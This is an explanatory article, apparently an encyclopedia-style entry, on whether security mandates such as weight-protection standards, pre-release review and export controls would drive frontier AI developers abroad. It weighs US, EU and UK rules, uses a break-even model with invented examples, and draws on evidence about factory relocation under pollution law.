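# Relocation of AI development in response to national security regulation

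## Security rules for frontier AI and what relocation would mean

Relocation of AI development in response to national security regulation happens when AI companies move some or all of their work to other countries because a government has imposed security requirements on them. The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. For years the American government left security mostly to the companies. It began to intervene in 2026, and several bills now before Congress would make voluntary practices mandatory. Opponents of strict rules often warn that developers will respond by leaving.

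A frontier developer's two defining assets are its model weights and its compute. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, describes them as parameters that scale the signals passing between the neurons of a network. They are stored as a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without paying for its training and can usually remove its safeguards with some further training. Compute is the specialised chips and data centres that train and run models. It is bulky, expensive and hard to hide, while weights fit on storage that one person can carry.

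States treat frontier AI as a security matter because of what the models can now do. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. According to CSIS, that episode pushed the White House, until then set on deregulation, to consider government review of models before release. A model with that skill is useful to any intelligence service, including a hostile one that steals a copy. Foreign companies can also train their own models on the outputs of a stronger American one without stealing the model itself, and Sen. Schiff's office (2026) announced a bipartisan bill in July against these "distillation attacks". On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule about a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres,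 according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Four kinds of rule

The most direct kind of security mandate is a legal duty to protect model weights, and the buildings and networks that hold them, to a set standard. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, provides the usual scale, with five security levels based on the resources of the attacker. A developer at level 1 can probably stop an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. Level 2 should stop a professional who spends some weeks and about $10,000 and takes whatever target is easiest. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders, with roughly ten experts, several months and $1 million. Level 4 covers routine operations by a leading state hacking service, with perhaps 100 people, a year and $10 million.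 Level 5 covers such a service's highest-priority operations, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. The low levels require competent corporate security, while level 5 requires isolated networks, hardware that limits how fast data can leave the building, and help from government security agencies. Depending on the level it sets, a mandate could require almost nothing new of a large company, or could require it to rebuild its data centres and change how its researchers work.

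Pre-release review or licensing applies later, when a developer wants to put a model on the market. Under a review, officials or approved outsiders examine the model first, and under a licence the developer also needs their consent. The main drawback for developers is delay, which matters a good deal because a model can lose its lead within months.

Export control laws require a licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule that extended these controls to the weights of the largest closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. In June 2026 the same administration used an export control directive against Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models.

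A government can regulate who works on frontier AI by requiring background checks or security clearances, or by barring foreign nationals from certain posts. Employees of American defence contractors already need a clearance before handling classified material. A similar rule would restrict AI companies more, because they recruit worldwide. Existing law on deemed exports, meaning the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country, could have part of the same effect without a new statute.

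### The American position in December 2026

No federal statute yet imposes security requirements written for frontier AI developers. The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), the order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and a voluntary framework that gives the government access to those models for up to 30 days before wider release. The White House shortened this period from 90 days in an earlier draft after industry objected. The government technology publication MeriTalk notes that the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

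Compliance with the order may not be voluntary in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposed licensing system as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach", which suggests that companies already wait for government approval before they release models. The June directive against Anthropic suggests the same. A developer deciding where to build would be unwise to rely on the text of the order alone.

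The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia also signed an accord with the White House in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) stresses that it is voluntary and relies on internal and external auditors. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Hashim and colleagues say the White House task force set the 31 December deadline, while the White House's statement presents it as something the companies agreed to. The audits cover whether models behave safely and stay out of systems they should not enter. The published milestones do not mention theft of model weights, which is a separate problem.

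For now, binding duties come from U.S. states. *United States*, Tam's survey for the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists California's law, in force since January 2026, New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's annual audits, which begin in 2028. CSIS compared nine frameworks, most of them state bills, and found that nearly all require security measures such as protecting model weights. California's law requires large developers to publish their approach to securing unreleased weights but does not set a security level they must meet.

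Five federal proposals would go further.

The FRONTIER Act addresses weights most explicitly. In the version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that covers the cybersecurity of its weights, and must pay for an independent audit every year. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Trahan's office also lists unauthorised access to weights among the incidents that a developer must report to the Commerce Department. A new under secretary there would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements, and would thus decide whether they are closer to RAND's level 2 or its level 4. Fines run up to $1 million per violation per day. Trahan has since reworked the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, describe a version that overrides only weaker state laws and adds audits of AI systems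 that help build their successors, and Obernolte has not signed on to it. As of 26 November, Trahan had published an outline of the new version but not its text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal of the same name. Hashim and colleagues rate the House draft the strongest of the current bills, partly because it would let a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cap how fast a developer's models gain capability. Most of the draft's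 provisions would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency review "covered foundation models" before release. According to MeriTalk, the review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers could then generally release a model only if they adopted the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Commerce Department, working with the defence and intelligence agencies, would write the rules for these models.

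Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft includes tests for serious risks, published safety plans, and regular review by registered outside evaluators. It would let the government stop a model only through a federal judge, and only for a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

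The proposals that state a size test differ in what they count. For comparison, the table also includes a sixth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown.

| Proposal | Whom it covers |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text), all frontier developers | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | The same, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months |
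| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | The same, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million in compute to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the prior year |
| Anthropic's framework of June 2026, the basis of its draft | Developers of very large models with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending |

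The FRONTIER tiers count a company together with its affiliates, so a developer could not fall below a threshold by splitting itself into subsidiaries. Neither Hashim and colleagues nor MeriTalk gives a threshold figure for MONITOR, the SAFE AI draft or the American AI Security Act. Their accounts and that of Baker Botts describe testing and release powers but do not mention a duty to secure model weights.

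None of these is close to passing. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but Trump remains in office, and AP reports that he has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects openings for bipartisan legislation but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. It also covers a more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Unlike the others, this bill would prevent developers from continuing that work at home in the meantime, however much they spent on compliance.

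### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union already has binding rules in its AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER figure, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. CSIS judges that the regime covers more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and keep both the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. Companies may sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code calls for each company to name the attackers it defends against, with insiders and non-state outsiders as the minimum, which is close to RAND's level 3. The Act does not require a licence before release, and its duties apply to models on the European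 market wherever the developer trained them.

Britain has no statute aimed at frontier developers. Its AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests models by agreement with the companies. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 companies signed in connection with a summit Britain co-hosted in 2024, are voluntary, and CSIS places them among the lightest frameworks it compared. The government has stronger powers under general law. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers of certain AI companies to notify the government, which can block the deal. This power applies to changes of ownership and does not set a standard for protecting model weights.

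### Five things that "relocation" can mean

Someone who predicts that AI developers will leave may have any of these in mind:

- The legal home moves. A company reincorporates abroad, or places a new parent company above itself in another country. Its laboratories, staff and data centres can stay exactly where they were.
- New training sites open abroad. The headquarters stay put, and the company builds or rents data centres elsewhere. The weights then sit under another government's law, within easier reach of its police and its spies.
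- Researchers leave. They carry know-how and, if they are honest, no weights. They may join a foreign rival, a university, or an overseas office of the same employer.
- New companies start elsewhere. A founder who would have chosen San Francisco picks London or Singapore.
- Foreign rivals gain share though nobody moves. Customers turn to developers who were abroad all along, because the home product has become dearer or later. Economists measure this kind of effect with a leakage rate, the share of activity lost at home that reappears abroad. If a rule cuts training at home by ten units and training abroad rises by four in response, the rate is 40 per cent.

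The harm depends on the form relocation takes. Lawmakers require companies to protect model weights so that hostile states can't get them. If a company reincorporates in Ireland but keeps training under guard in Texas, the United States loses some tax revenue and perhaps some influence, but little security. Moving a training cluster to a country with lax protection could defeat the purpose of the rule even if the headquarters stayed. If foreign rivals gain market share, the home country's weights are as safe as before, but its lead over other countries shrinks.

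Different kinds of relocation also leave different evidence. A reincorporation leaves a public filing. A new foreign data centre is easy to see, but the reason for building it abroad is hard to determine, since cheap power or foreign investment may explain it better than any rule does. A company that was never founded at home leaves no record there, so a lack of visible departures does not show whether a rule has driven activity away.

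The rules also differ in how they affect relocation. Rules that apply only above thresholds in the hundreds of millions of dollars give a start-up of twenty people no immediate reason to go abroad, while staff vetting could send a foreign researcher home in its first month. A release licence slows sales, which helps rivals, but a developer can't avoid it by training elsewhere if it also covers models trained abroad. An export licence for weights may give a developer a reason to leave, but it also gives the government a way to stop the weights from leaving.

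## How costly a rule must be before leaving pays

A security rule gives a developer a reason to leave only if the costs it would escape exceed the costs of going. A company gains by leaving if

(1 − f)·C·T + S > M + D·T + p·B

The left side adds up the gains:

- C is the yearly cost of complying with the rule at home. It includes delays and slower research as well as guards and equipment, but only what the rule adds. A company that would have encrypted its weights anyway can't save that money by moving.
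- f is the share of C that still applies after the move. It is high when the home country's rule has extraterritorial reach, meaning that it still binds a firm or product abroad, or when the host country has a similar rule.
- T is the number of years the company counts.
- S is the subsidy the host offers, in cash, tax relief or cheap power.

The right side adds up the losses:

- M is the one-off cost of moving, including contracts the company must still pay for and months of lost work.
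- D is the yearly profit that the company loses because the old location was better for business.
- p is the chance that a government blocks the move or punishes the company for it, and B is the loss if that happens. A later section covers the legal powers involved.

If f equals 1, C drops out. A government could then impose even a very expensive rule without giving developers a reason to leave, because the cost would be the same everywhere.

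### An invented example

An imaginary developer has large operations at home and looks five years ahead (T = 5). Half of its compliance cost would follow it abroad (f = 0.5). The host offers $5 billion (S). Moving costs $10 billion (M), and the developer would earn $3 billion a year less in the new location (D). The exit has a 30 per cent chance of being blocked (p), which would cost the developer $50 billion (B).

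If compliance costs $2 billion a year, leaving saves $1 billion a year for five years, and a $5 billion subsidy brings the gain to $10 billion. Leaving costs $40 billion: $10 billion for the move, $15 billion in lost profit and $15 billion for the risk of a blocked exit, so the company stays. If compliance costs C billion dollars a year, the gain from leaving is 2.5C + 5 billion dollars. The company breaks even on leaving when compliance costs $14 billion a year, seven times the initial figure.

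The break-even moves a lot when one term changes and the others stay the same:

| Change to the example | Break-even compliance cost per year |
|---|---|
| None | $14 billion |
| Most of the cost follows the company abroad (f = 0.9) | $70 billion |
| None of the cost follows it (f = 0) | $7 billion |
| No risk of a blocked exit (p = 0) | $8 billion |
| The old location is worth $10 billion a year (D = 10) | $28 billion |
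| The company counts ten years (T = 10) | $10 billion |
| The host pays $20 billion (S = 20) | $8 billion |

The share of a rule's cost that the company can avoid by leaving matters most, so a forecast that the rule will drive developers out needs an estimate of that share as well as of the total cost. If the host paid a subsidy of more than $40 billion, this company would leave even without the rule, and it would be a mistake to blame the rule for the move.

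The inequality's simplifications mostly make leaving look better than it is. It does not discount future savings. With a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the break-even rises from $14 billion to about $16.6 billion, because the company pays for the move first and saves later. The inequality also includes the full savings even when a government stops the move. If a blocked company keeps its old location and gets neither the savings nor the subsidy, the break-even is about $18 billion. A cautious company also has a reason to wait, because Congress might repeal the rule after an election and a move is hard to reverse.

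Expected controls on exit, by contrast, give a company a reason to leave early. If the company thinks the chance of a blocked exit is 10 per cent this year and will be 60 per cent next year, its break-even compliance cost is $10 billion this year and $20 billion next year. If complying would cost between $10 billion and $20 billion, leaving pays only if the company goes this year.

### A company with nothing to move

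A founder choosing where to start has no data centres to abandon, and a government is unlikely to block a company that doesn't exist yet. Suppose compliance would cost the new company $300 million a year, half of which it could avoid by starting abroad, and that being abroad would reduce its profit by $100 million a year. If there are no other costs or benefits, starting abroad leaves the company $50 million a year better off, so it pays over any number of years.

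Exempting small companies from the rule removes the incentive to found abroad, because C is zero and the founder would still lose $0.5 billion by leaving. Even if the company outgrows the exemption after two of the five years, founding abroad saves $0.45 billion in the remaining three, which is still less than the loss. A founder who looks ten years ahead would save $1.2 billion and lose $1 billion, so might still leave. But by the time the rule applies, a company that started at home has staff, contracts and customers there, and its position is closer to the first example.

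The thresholds in bills now before Congress would cover most such cases. A company below the FRONTIER Act's spending line for large developers spends less than about $333 million a year on AI. Compliance costs of $300 million would nearly double the AI budget of a company just below that line.

### What high security costs

There is no settled public estimate of what the upper security levels would cost. RAND warns that if AI advances quickly, adequate protection will need large investments that start at once. Engineers are still working out what those investments would pay for. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first revision of a standard for level 5, was published in May. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including AI company decision-makers, chip suppliers and data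 centre operators, are developing the standard and a technical roadmap.

Some of the equipment doesn't exist yet either. The online essay *Implications of the AI security gap* cites RAND's recommendation to develop special hardware modules for protecting models while they run. RAND also lists strict limits on software suppliers at level 5, such as using only software the company wrote itself or got from an extremely reliable source. The essay speculates that a list of all the software researchers at one frontier developer use would be longer than the essay. If that is right, much of the cost would be slower research, which an equipment budget wouldn't include.

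Government could pay part of the cost. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. Public money for security at home would weaken the case for moving, because it would lower C and a developer that left would lose the funding.

### What developers earn and spend

The best figures for OpenAI come from its 2025 accounts, which Zitron (2026) published in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. He worked from leaked documents that he describes as audited, and says the Financial Times verified them independently. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. It spent $19.18 billion on research and development, $10.59 billion of which went to Microsoft. Revenue has grown quickly since. The Paypers'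 *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters source who said in October that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was $50 billion. OpenAI declined to comment.

Anthropic's figures come from its stock market filings, and those for 2026 are unaudited. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Third-quarter revenue alone was $16.96 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The only figure for research is an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that at least $5.93 billion of the company's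 $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use.

The table sets the invented compliance costs beside these amounts.

| Real figure | Amount | $2 billion as a share | $14 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI revenue, 2025 | $13.07 billion | 15% | 107% |
| OpenAI research and development, 2025 | $19.18 billion | 10% | 73% |
| Anthropic revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | 44% | 305% |
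| Anthropic revenue, first nine months of 2026 at a yearly rate | $44.3 billion | 5% | 32% |
| Anthropic revenue, third quarter of 2026 at a yearly rate | $67.8 billion | 3% | 21% |

A rule costing $14 billion would have consumed all of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. It would take about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue at the latest rate, which is painful but conceivable. Revenue growth can make a seemingly ruinous rule look modest within a year.

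Two rough calculations suggest what C might be for a company of Anthropic's present size. The first concerns review before release, for which the American AI Security Act would allow 30 days. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter. If each new model raises revenue by 10 per cent and the company releases three a year, delaying each by 30 days would cost about $1.7 billion in revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar in the first half of the year after paying for serving, partner fees and marketing, so the lost profit would be about $1.1 billion. Leaving would avoid none of this loss if the review also covered models trained abroad.

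The second calculation assumes that strict security slows research by 10 per cent. At the first-half spending rate, that would waste about $1.2 billion of research compute a year. Both 10 per cent figures are guesses, and neither calculation includes guards, buildings or new hardware. The two losses total $2.3 billion, so the omitted costs would have to be five times that to reach the invented break-even point.

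The cost of moving is easier to estimate. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and moving them all would cost roughly $1 billion at an assumed $200,000 each. Compute contracts are a much bigger obstacle. Observer reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. The company must pay for much of this whether it uses the capacity or not, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*. If leaving made a tenth of that year's payments useless, the loss would be about $7 billion. Changing only the company's legal home would not cause this loss.

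Moving quickly would cost more. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on two items, one of them $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which it said costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. A developer that moved its training in a hurry would have to buy on similar terms and would also lose time. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, so a move that set it back three months would have cost it that much revenue in a single quarter. The invented $10 billion for M is probably too low for a company this size.

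### Location rents

D is a location rent, the extra profit that a firm earns because of where it is and would lose by moving. An AI developer in San Francisco can hire from nearby firms, meet its investors in person and hear early which methods work. Part of this benefit goes to employees and landlords through high pay and rents, and D is what the company keeps.

The economists Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman modelled two regions in their 2004 article *Agglomeration, Integration and Tax Harmonisation*, a core where industry has clustered and a periphery without it. Firms in the core earn extra profit, or rent, because the other firms are there. The core's government can therefore tax them more heavily than the periphery does, and they will stay as long as the extra tax is smaller than the rent. Many people had expected instead that free movement of capital would force countries to cut taxes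 until they all reached the lowest rate.

A security rule acts like such a tax. Even if moving were free, with no subsidy and no risk of a blocked exit, the developer in the first example would stay as long as its avoidable compliance cost was below $3 billion a year, which means a total cost below $6 billion. Its break-even also falls towards that figure as it counts more years, because the one-off costs matter less over a longer period.

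In the model, the rent first grows and then shrinks as trade gets easier. At an intermediate stage, firms can sell everywhere from the core and still gain by clustering there. When trade costs nearly vanish, location hardly matters and the rent disappears. AI developers' rents could last even though they already sell access to their models across borders at almost no extra cost, because they can't get chips, power and experienced researchers equally easily everywhere.

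The rent also depends on what other firms do. In the first example, the company loses $3 billion a year by leaving its neighbours behind. If all the neighbours moved too, D would be zero and the break-even would drop from $14 billion to $8 billion. If compliance costs were $10 billion, each company would stay if it expected the others to stay and leave if it expected them to leave. A few large departures could therefore lead other companies to leave, so the fact that nobody left under a mild rule is only weak evidence that they would stay under a much costlier one.

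### Fixed costs and costs per unit

Some compliance costs, such as those of an annual audit or the design of an isolated network, are mostly fixed and hardly grow with the size of the company. A fixed cost of $1 billion a year would have been 22 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 but would be about 1.5 per cent at its latest rate. Fixed costs therefore hurt small developers most, which is why the size threshold mattered so much to the imaginary founder. They have little effect on a large company's prices, because they don't raise the cost of serving one more customer.

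Other costs rise with each unit of work, such as the cost of keeping every chip in a specially protected building. If a rule had added 5 per cent to the cost of compute, Anthropic would have paid nearly $450 million more in the first half of 2026. It would have had to raise its prices or accept lower profits. But it could avoid such costs gradually. Putting a tenth of its compute abroad would save a tenth of the charge, and nothing on a company-wide audit.

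A developer chooses a site for each new data centre, and moving one it has not yet built costs close to nothing. It could therefore shift much of its training abroad over several years without ever deciding to leave. Existing buildings matter less in this choice. Once a developer has rebuilt them to meet a security standard, it can't recover the money by leaving, so its incentive to leave is strongest before the compliance deadline.

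### Leakage

The leakage rate can combine two different effects, relocation by home developers and growth among their foreign rivals. Suppose home developers use 100 units of compute a year for training and foreign developers use 50. After a new rule, training at home falls to 90 units. One home developer moves 4 units overseas, and foreign rivals train 2 units more because they have gained customers. Training abroad rises by 6 units and training at home falls by 10, so the leakage rate is 60 per cent. Worldwide training falls from 150 units to 146.

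Only the 4 units involve relocation. The other 2 leaked although no company moved. Anthropic has warned investors about this second kind of leakage. Its filing, as summarized in *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), lists the risk that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster. Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is evidence that Anthropic considers the effect possible, but not of how large it would be.

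A high leakage rate need not mean a large loss. A 60 per cent rate on a 10-unit fall means that 6 units moved, while a 10 per cent rate on a 70-unit fall means that 7 did. The rate also treats all units alike, which is a serious weakness when the aim is security. At the same 60 per cent rate, moving routine experiments would change little, but moving the training run for a company's strongest model could leave its weights less safe than before the rule.

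## What factories and banks did when rules became costlier

The break-even figures above are for a hypothetical company. Economists have spent decades measuring how much activity moved elsewhere when real companies in other industries faced expensive rules. The best evidence comes from American factories after Congress tightened pollution law in the 1970s, and from banks, which can move money far more easily than a manufacturer can move a steelworks.

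### A small shift or an exodus

Economists distinguish the pollution haven effect from the pollution haven hypothesis. The effect is that stricter rules at home reduce net exports or investment in the regulated industry, perhaps by very little. The hypothesis is the much stronger claim that polluting industries gather in countries with weak rules once trade barriers fall, and it can be false even if the effect exists. Taylor (2004), in *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, called the hypothesis "one of the most hotly debated predictions in all of international economics".

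A model from Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, helps to explain why. Two countries can make the same goods with the same methods. The home country charges τ for each unit of pollution, and the foreign country charges τ*, which is lower. A unit of production costs w in labour and capital at home and w* abroad. If α is the share of an industry's revenue that goes on pollution charges, the home country is the cheaper place to produce when

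w/w* < (τ*/τ)^(α/(1 − α))

Suppose labour and capital cost 20 per cent less at home, and the home pollution charge is twice the foreign one. The home country keeps every industry with α below about 24 per cent. If it raises its charge to three times the foreign level, the cut-off drops to about 17 per cent. Industries with α between 17 and 24 per cent leave, which is a pollution haven effect, and cleaner ones stay because home is still cheaper overall. The 20 per cent advantage works like a location rent, without which the home country would lose every industry that pollutes at all.

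Evidence for the larger claim is thin. Ederington, Minier and Levinson found that American manufacturing shifted substantially towards cleaner industries between 1972 and 1994, as one would expect if dirty industries had moved abroad. But American imports also became cleaner over those years, and the economists found no connection between the shift and the period's tariff cuts.

### Why early studies found nothing

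For a long time economists could not find even the small effect. Most early studies compared industries or places at a single moment, a seriously flawed method because strict rules and polluting industry tend to occur in the same places for the same reasons. American counties with dirty air face the strictest federal rules, and many have dirty air because manufacturers have always found them good places to build. Comparing counties can therefore make strict rules look harmless, or even attractive to manufacturers. Comparing American states in 2026 would mislead in the same way, since California has both a frontier AI law and most of the leading developers.

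The usual measure of strictness is the share of an industry's value added (roughly, sales minus the cost of bought-in materials) that it spends on controlling pollution. This measure can also mislead, because the average for a sector can fall when a rule drives out its dirtiest industry. Suppose a sector consists of two industries of equal size, a clean one that spends 2 per cent of its value added on pollution control and a dirty one that spends 10 per cent, so the average is 6 per cent. A new rule would raise the two figures to 3 and 15 per cent, but the dirty industry closes and imports replace it. Official statistics now show an average of 3 per cent. Costs appear to have halved while imports rose, so the rule appears not to have caused the rise in imports.

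Levinson and Taylor found that measured pollution control costs in the United States rose sharply in the late 1970s and then levelled off. When they held the mix of industries fixed as it was in 1974, costs came out higher, because production had since moved towards cleaner industries. A survey of security spending among AI companies would likewise understate the cost of regulation if the companies with the highest costs left first.

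Foreign rules can also hide the effect. If Canada tightens its own pollution law at the same time as the United States, American producers have no new reason to move, and a researcher who looks only at the American rule will conclude that rules don't affect where firms produce. In the inequality above, f would then be close to 1.

Better data dealt with part of this problem. *Location Decisions of U.S. Polluting Plants* (2014) attributes the change in findings to detailed data that follow the same places or plants over many years, and to statistical methods that allow for hidden differences between them. Comparing an industry with its own past removes the influence of anything constant, such as a nearby coalfield. *Pollution Havens* (2022) lists four studies of how American environmental policy affected the country's trade, and all four found that stricter rules raised net imports (imports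 minus exports). Three of the studies have authors in common, so the agreement among the four is slightly weaker evidence than it would be from independent teams.

### American trade with Canada and Mexico

Levinson and Taylor's own estimates cover about 130 manufacturing sectors from 1977 to 1986, when American pollution costs were growing fastest. A simple comparison of sectors is confusing because the United States bought relatively clean goods from Mexico, where rules were presumably lax, and pollution-intensive goods from Canada, where they were presumably strict. This was probably because Mexico had cheap labour and Canada had natural resources.

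When each sector is instead compared with its own past, its net imports from Mexico rose by 0.064 per cent of its American sales for each extra percentage point of value added that it spent on pollution control. Its net imports from Canada rose by 0.53 per cent of those sales. The Canadian figure is about eight times as large, but the United States also imported about seven times as much from Canada.

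The dirtiest producers were still dropping out of the cost figures. To address this, Levinson and Taylor needed an instrument, which is something that raises a sector's pollution costs without otherwise affecting its trade. They used the fact that American states set much of their own environmental policy. For example, if other industries pollute heavily in the states where furniture makers operate, those states may tighten their rules, and furniture makers pay more for reasons unrelated to foreign competition in furniture. They built such measures for 14 pollutants and added each state's income, since richer residents tend to want cleaner air. With the instruments, the estimates rose to 0.144 for Mexico and 0.792 for Canada.

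The table converts these larger estimates into 1982 dollars. It compares the rise in net imports that Levinson and Taylor attribute to pollution costs with the growth in total trade (imports plus exports) over the period.

| Per sector | Mexico | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Average sector: net imports due to pollution costs | $14 million | $79 million |
| Average sector: growth in all trade | $154 million | $601 million |
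| Twenty sectors with the largest cost increases: net imports due to pollution costs | $82 million | $453 million |
| The same twenty: growth in all trade | $143 million | $595 million |

Pollution costs account for roughly a tenth of the growth in trade in the average sector and more than half in the twenty hardest-hit sectors. Levinson and Taylor caution that estimates made for the average may be inaccurate at the extremes.

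These amounts are small relative to the sectors' output. The average sector shipped $15.6 billion of goods a year, so the combined shift of $93 million was about 0.6 per cent of its shipments. The hardest-hit sectors shipped about $21 billion each, and their shift of $535 million was about 2.5 per cent. Both percentages leave out trade with the rest of the world. Still, nearly all of the production stayed, even though pollution costs for the average sector had roughly doubled as a share of value added.

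The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The instruments fail a standard statistical check, the Sargan test, which suggests that at least some of them affect trade in some other way. When Levinson and Taylor varied the method, the Mexican estimate ranged from 0.080 to 0.300 and the Canadian one from 0.571 to 1.73, but every version was higher than the simpler estimate.

### Multinationals under the Clean Air Act

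Trade figures can't distinguish a company that moves from one that loses customers to a foreign rival. For relocation itself, the closest study is Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, which follows American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. (FDI is foreign direct investment, the building or buying of businesses abroad.)

Hanna used differences in how strictly the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 regulate plants. Every year, the Environmental Protection Agency checks each county's air for four pollutants. If a county fails for one of them, plants there that emit it face much tougher rules. Existing plants usually have to refit their equipment, and new ones must install the best available controls. Two companies in the same industry can therefore face very different costs depending on where their plants are, and the same company's costs can change from year to year.

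Hanna explained in a 2006 draft of the article that this made it possible to compare a company with its competitors, with its own cleaner divisions and with itself in earlier years. The data covered 2,235 companies. On average, strict rules applied to 6 per cent of a company's plants in a given industry. This level of regulation increased companies' foreign assets in that industry by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent. The added foreign assets equalled about 0.6 per cent of the multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries.

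When companies moved production abroad, their foreign output rose more than their foreign assets, which suggests that they ran their existing foreign plants harder. The rules had no detectable effect on whether a company started a new foreign investment, or on the number of countries where it invested. Large companies accounted for most of the response. Foreign assets in developing countries grew by almost the same percentage as foreign assets overall, so companies did not favour poor countries.

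A developer that already rents data centres in several countries is in a similar position to these companies. It could respond to a security mandate by sending more work to those sites, without announcing a departure. There is some evidence that regulated companies then sent more goods back to the United States, but the estimates are too imprecise to rely on.

Hanna's estimate probably understates the effect of a nationwide rule. A company in a county with dirty air could move to a cleaner county instead of a foreign country, and earlier research that Hanna cites found that companies did tend to choose cleaner counties for new plants. The ozone rules, which affected the most counties and so left the fewest places to go within the United States, had a clear effect on foreign investment. The carbon monoxide rules, which earlier work had found to be the most damaging to domestic manufacturing,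 also had an effect, though the estimate is less precise. Hanna detected no effect from the rules on sulphur dioxide and particulates. AI developers can respond to a state law by moving to another state, but a federal mandate would remove that option.

But the sample includes only companies that had operations abroad at some point, so the average American manufacturer probably responded less. The largest AI companies are already multinational, so this limitation matters mainly for smaller ones.

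Hanna also checked whether the size of the response was plausible by comparing it with the effect of taxes. Environmental compliance cost American manufacturers roughly 2 per cent of production costs, or about 12 per cent of a multinational's profits. Evidence on how foreign investors respond to taxes suggests that a 12 per cent tax on profits would raise investment abroad by nearly 7 per cent, which is close to the 5.3 per cent Hanna measured. A rule therefore seems to affect investment abroad much as a tax of the same size would, at least when the costs are modest.

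### Which industries moved

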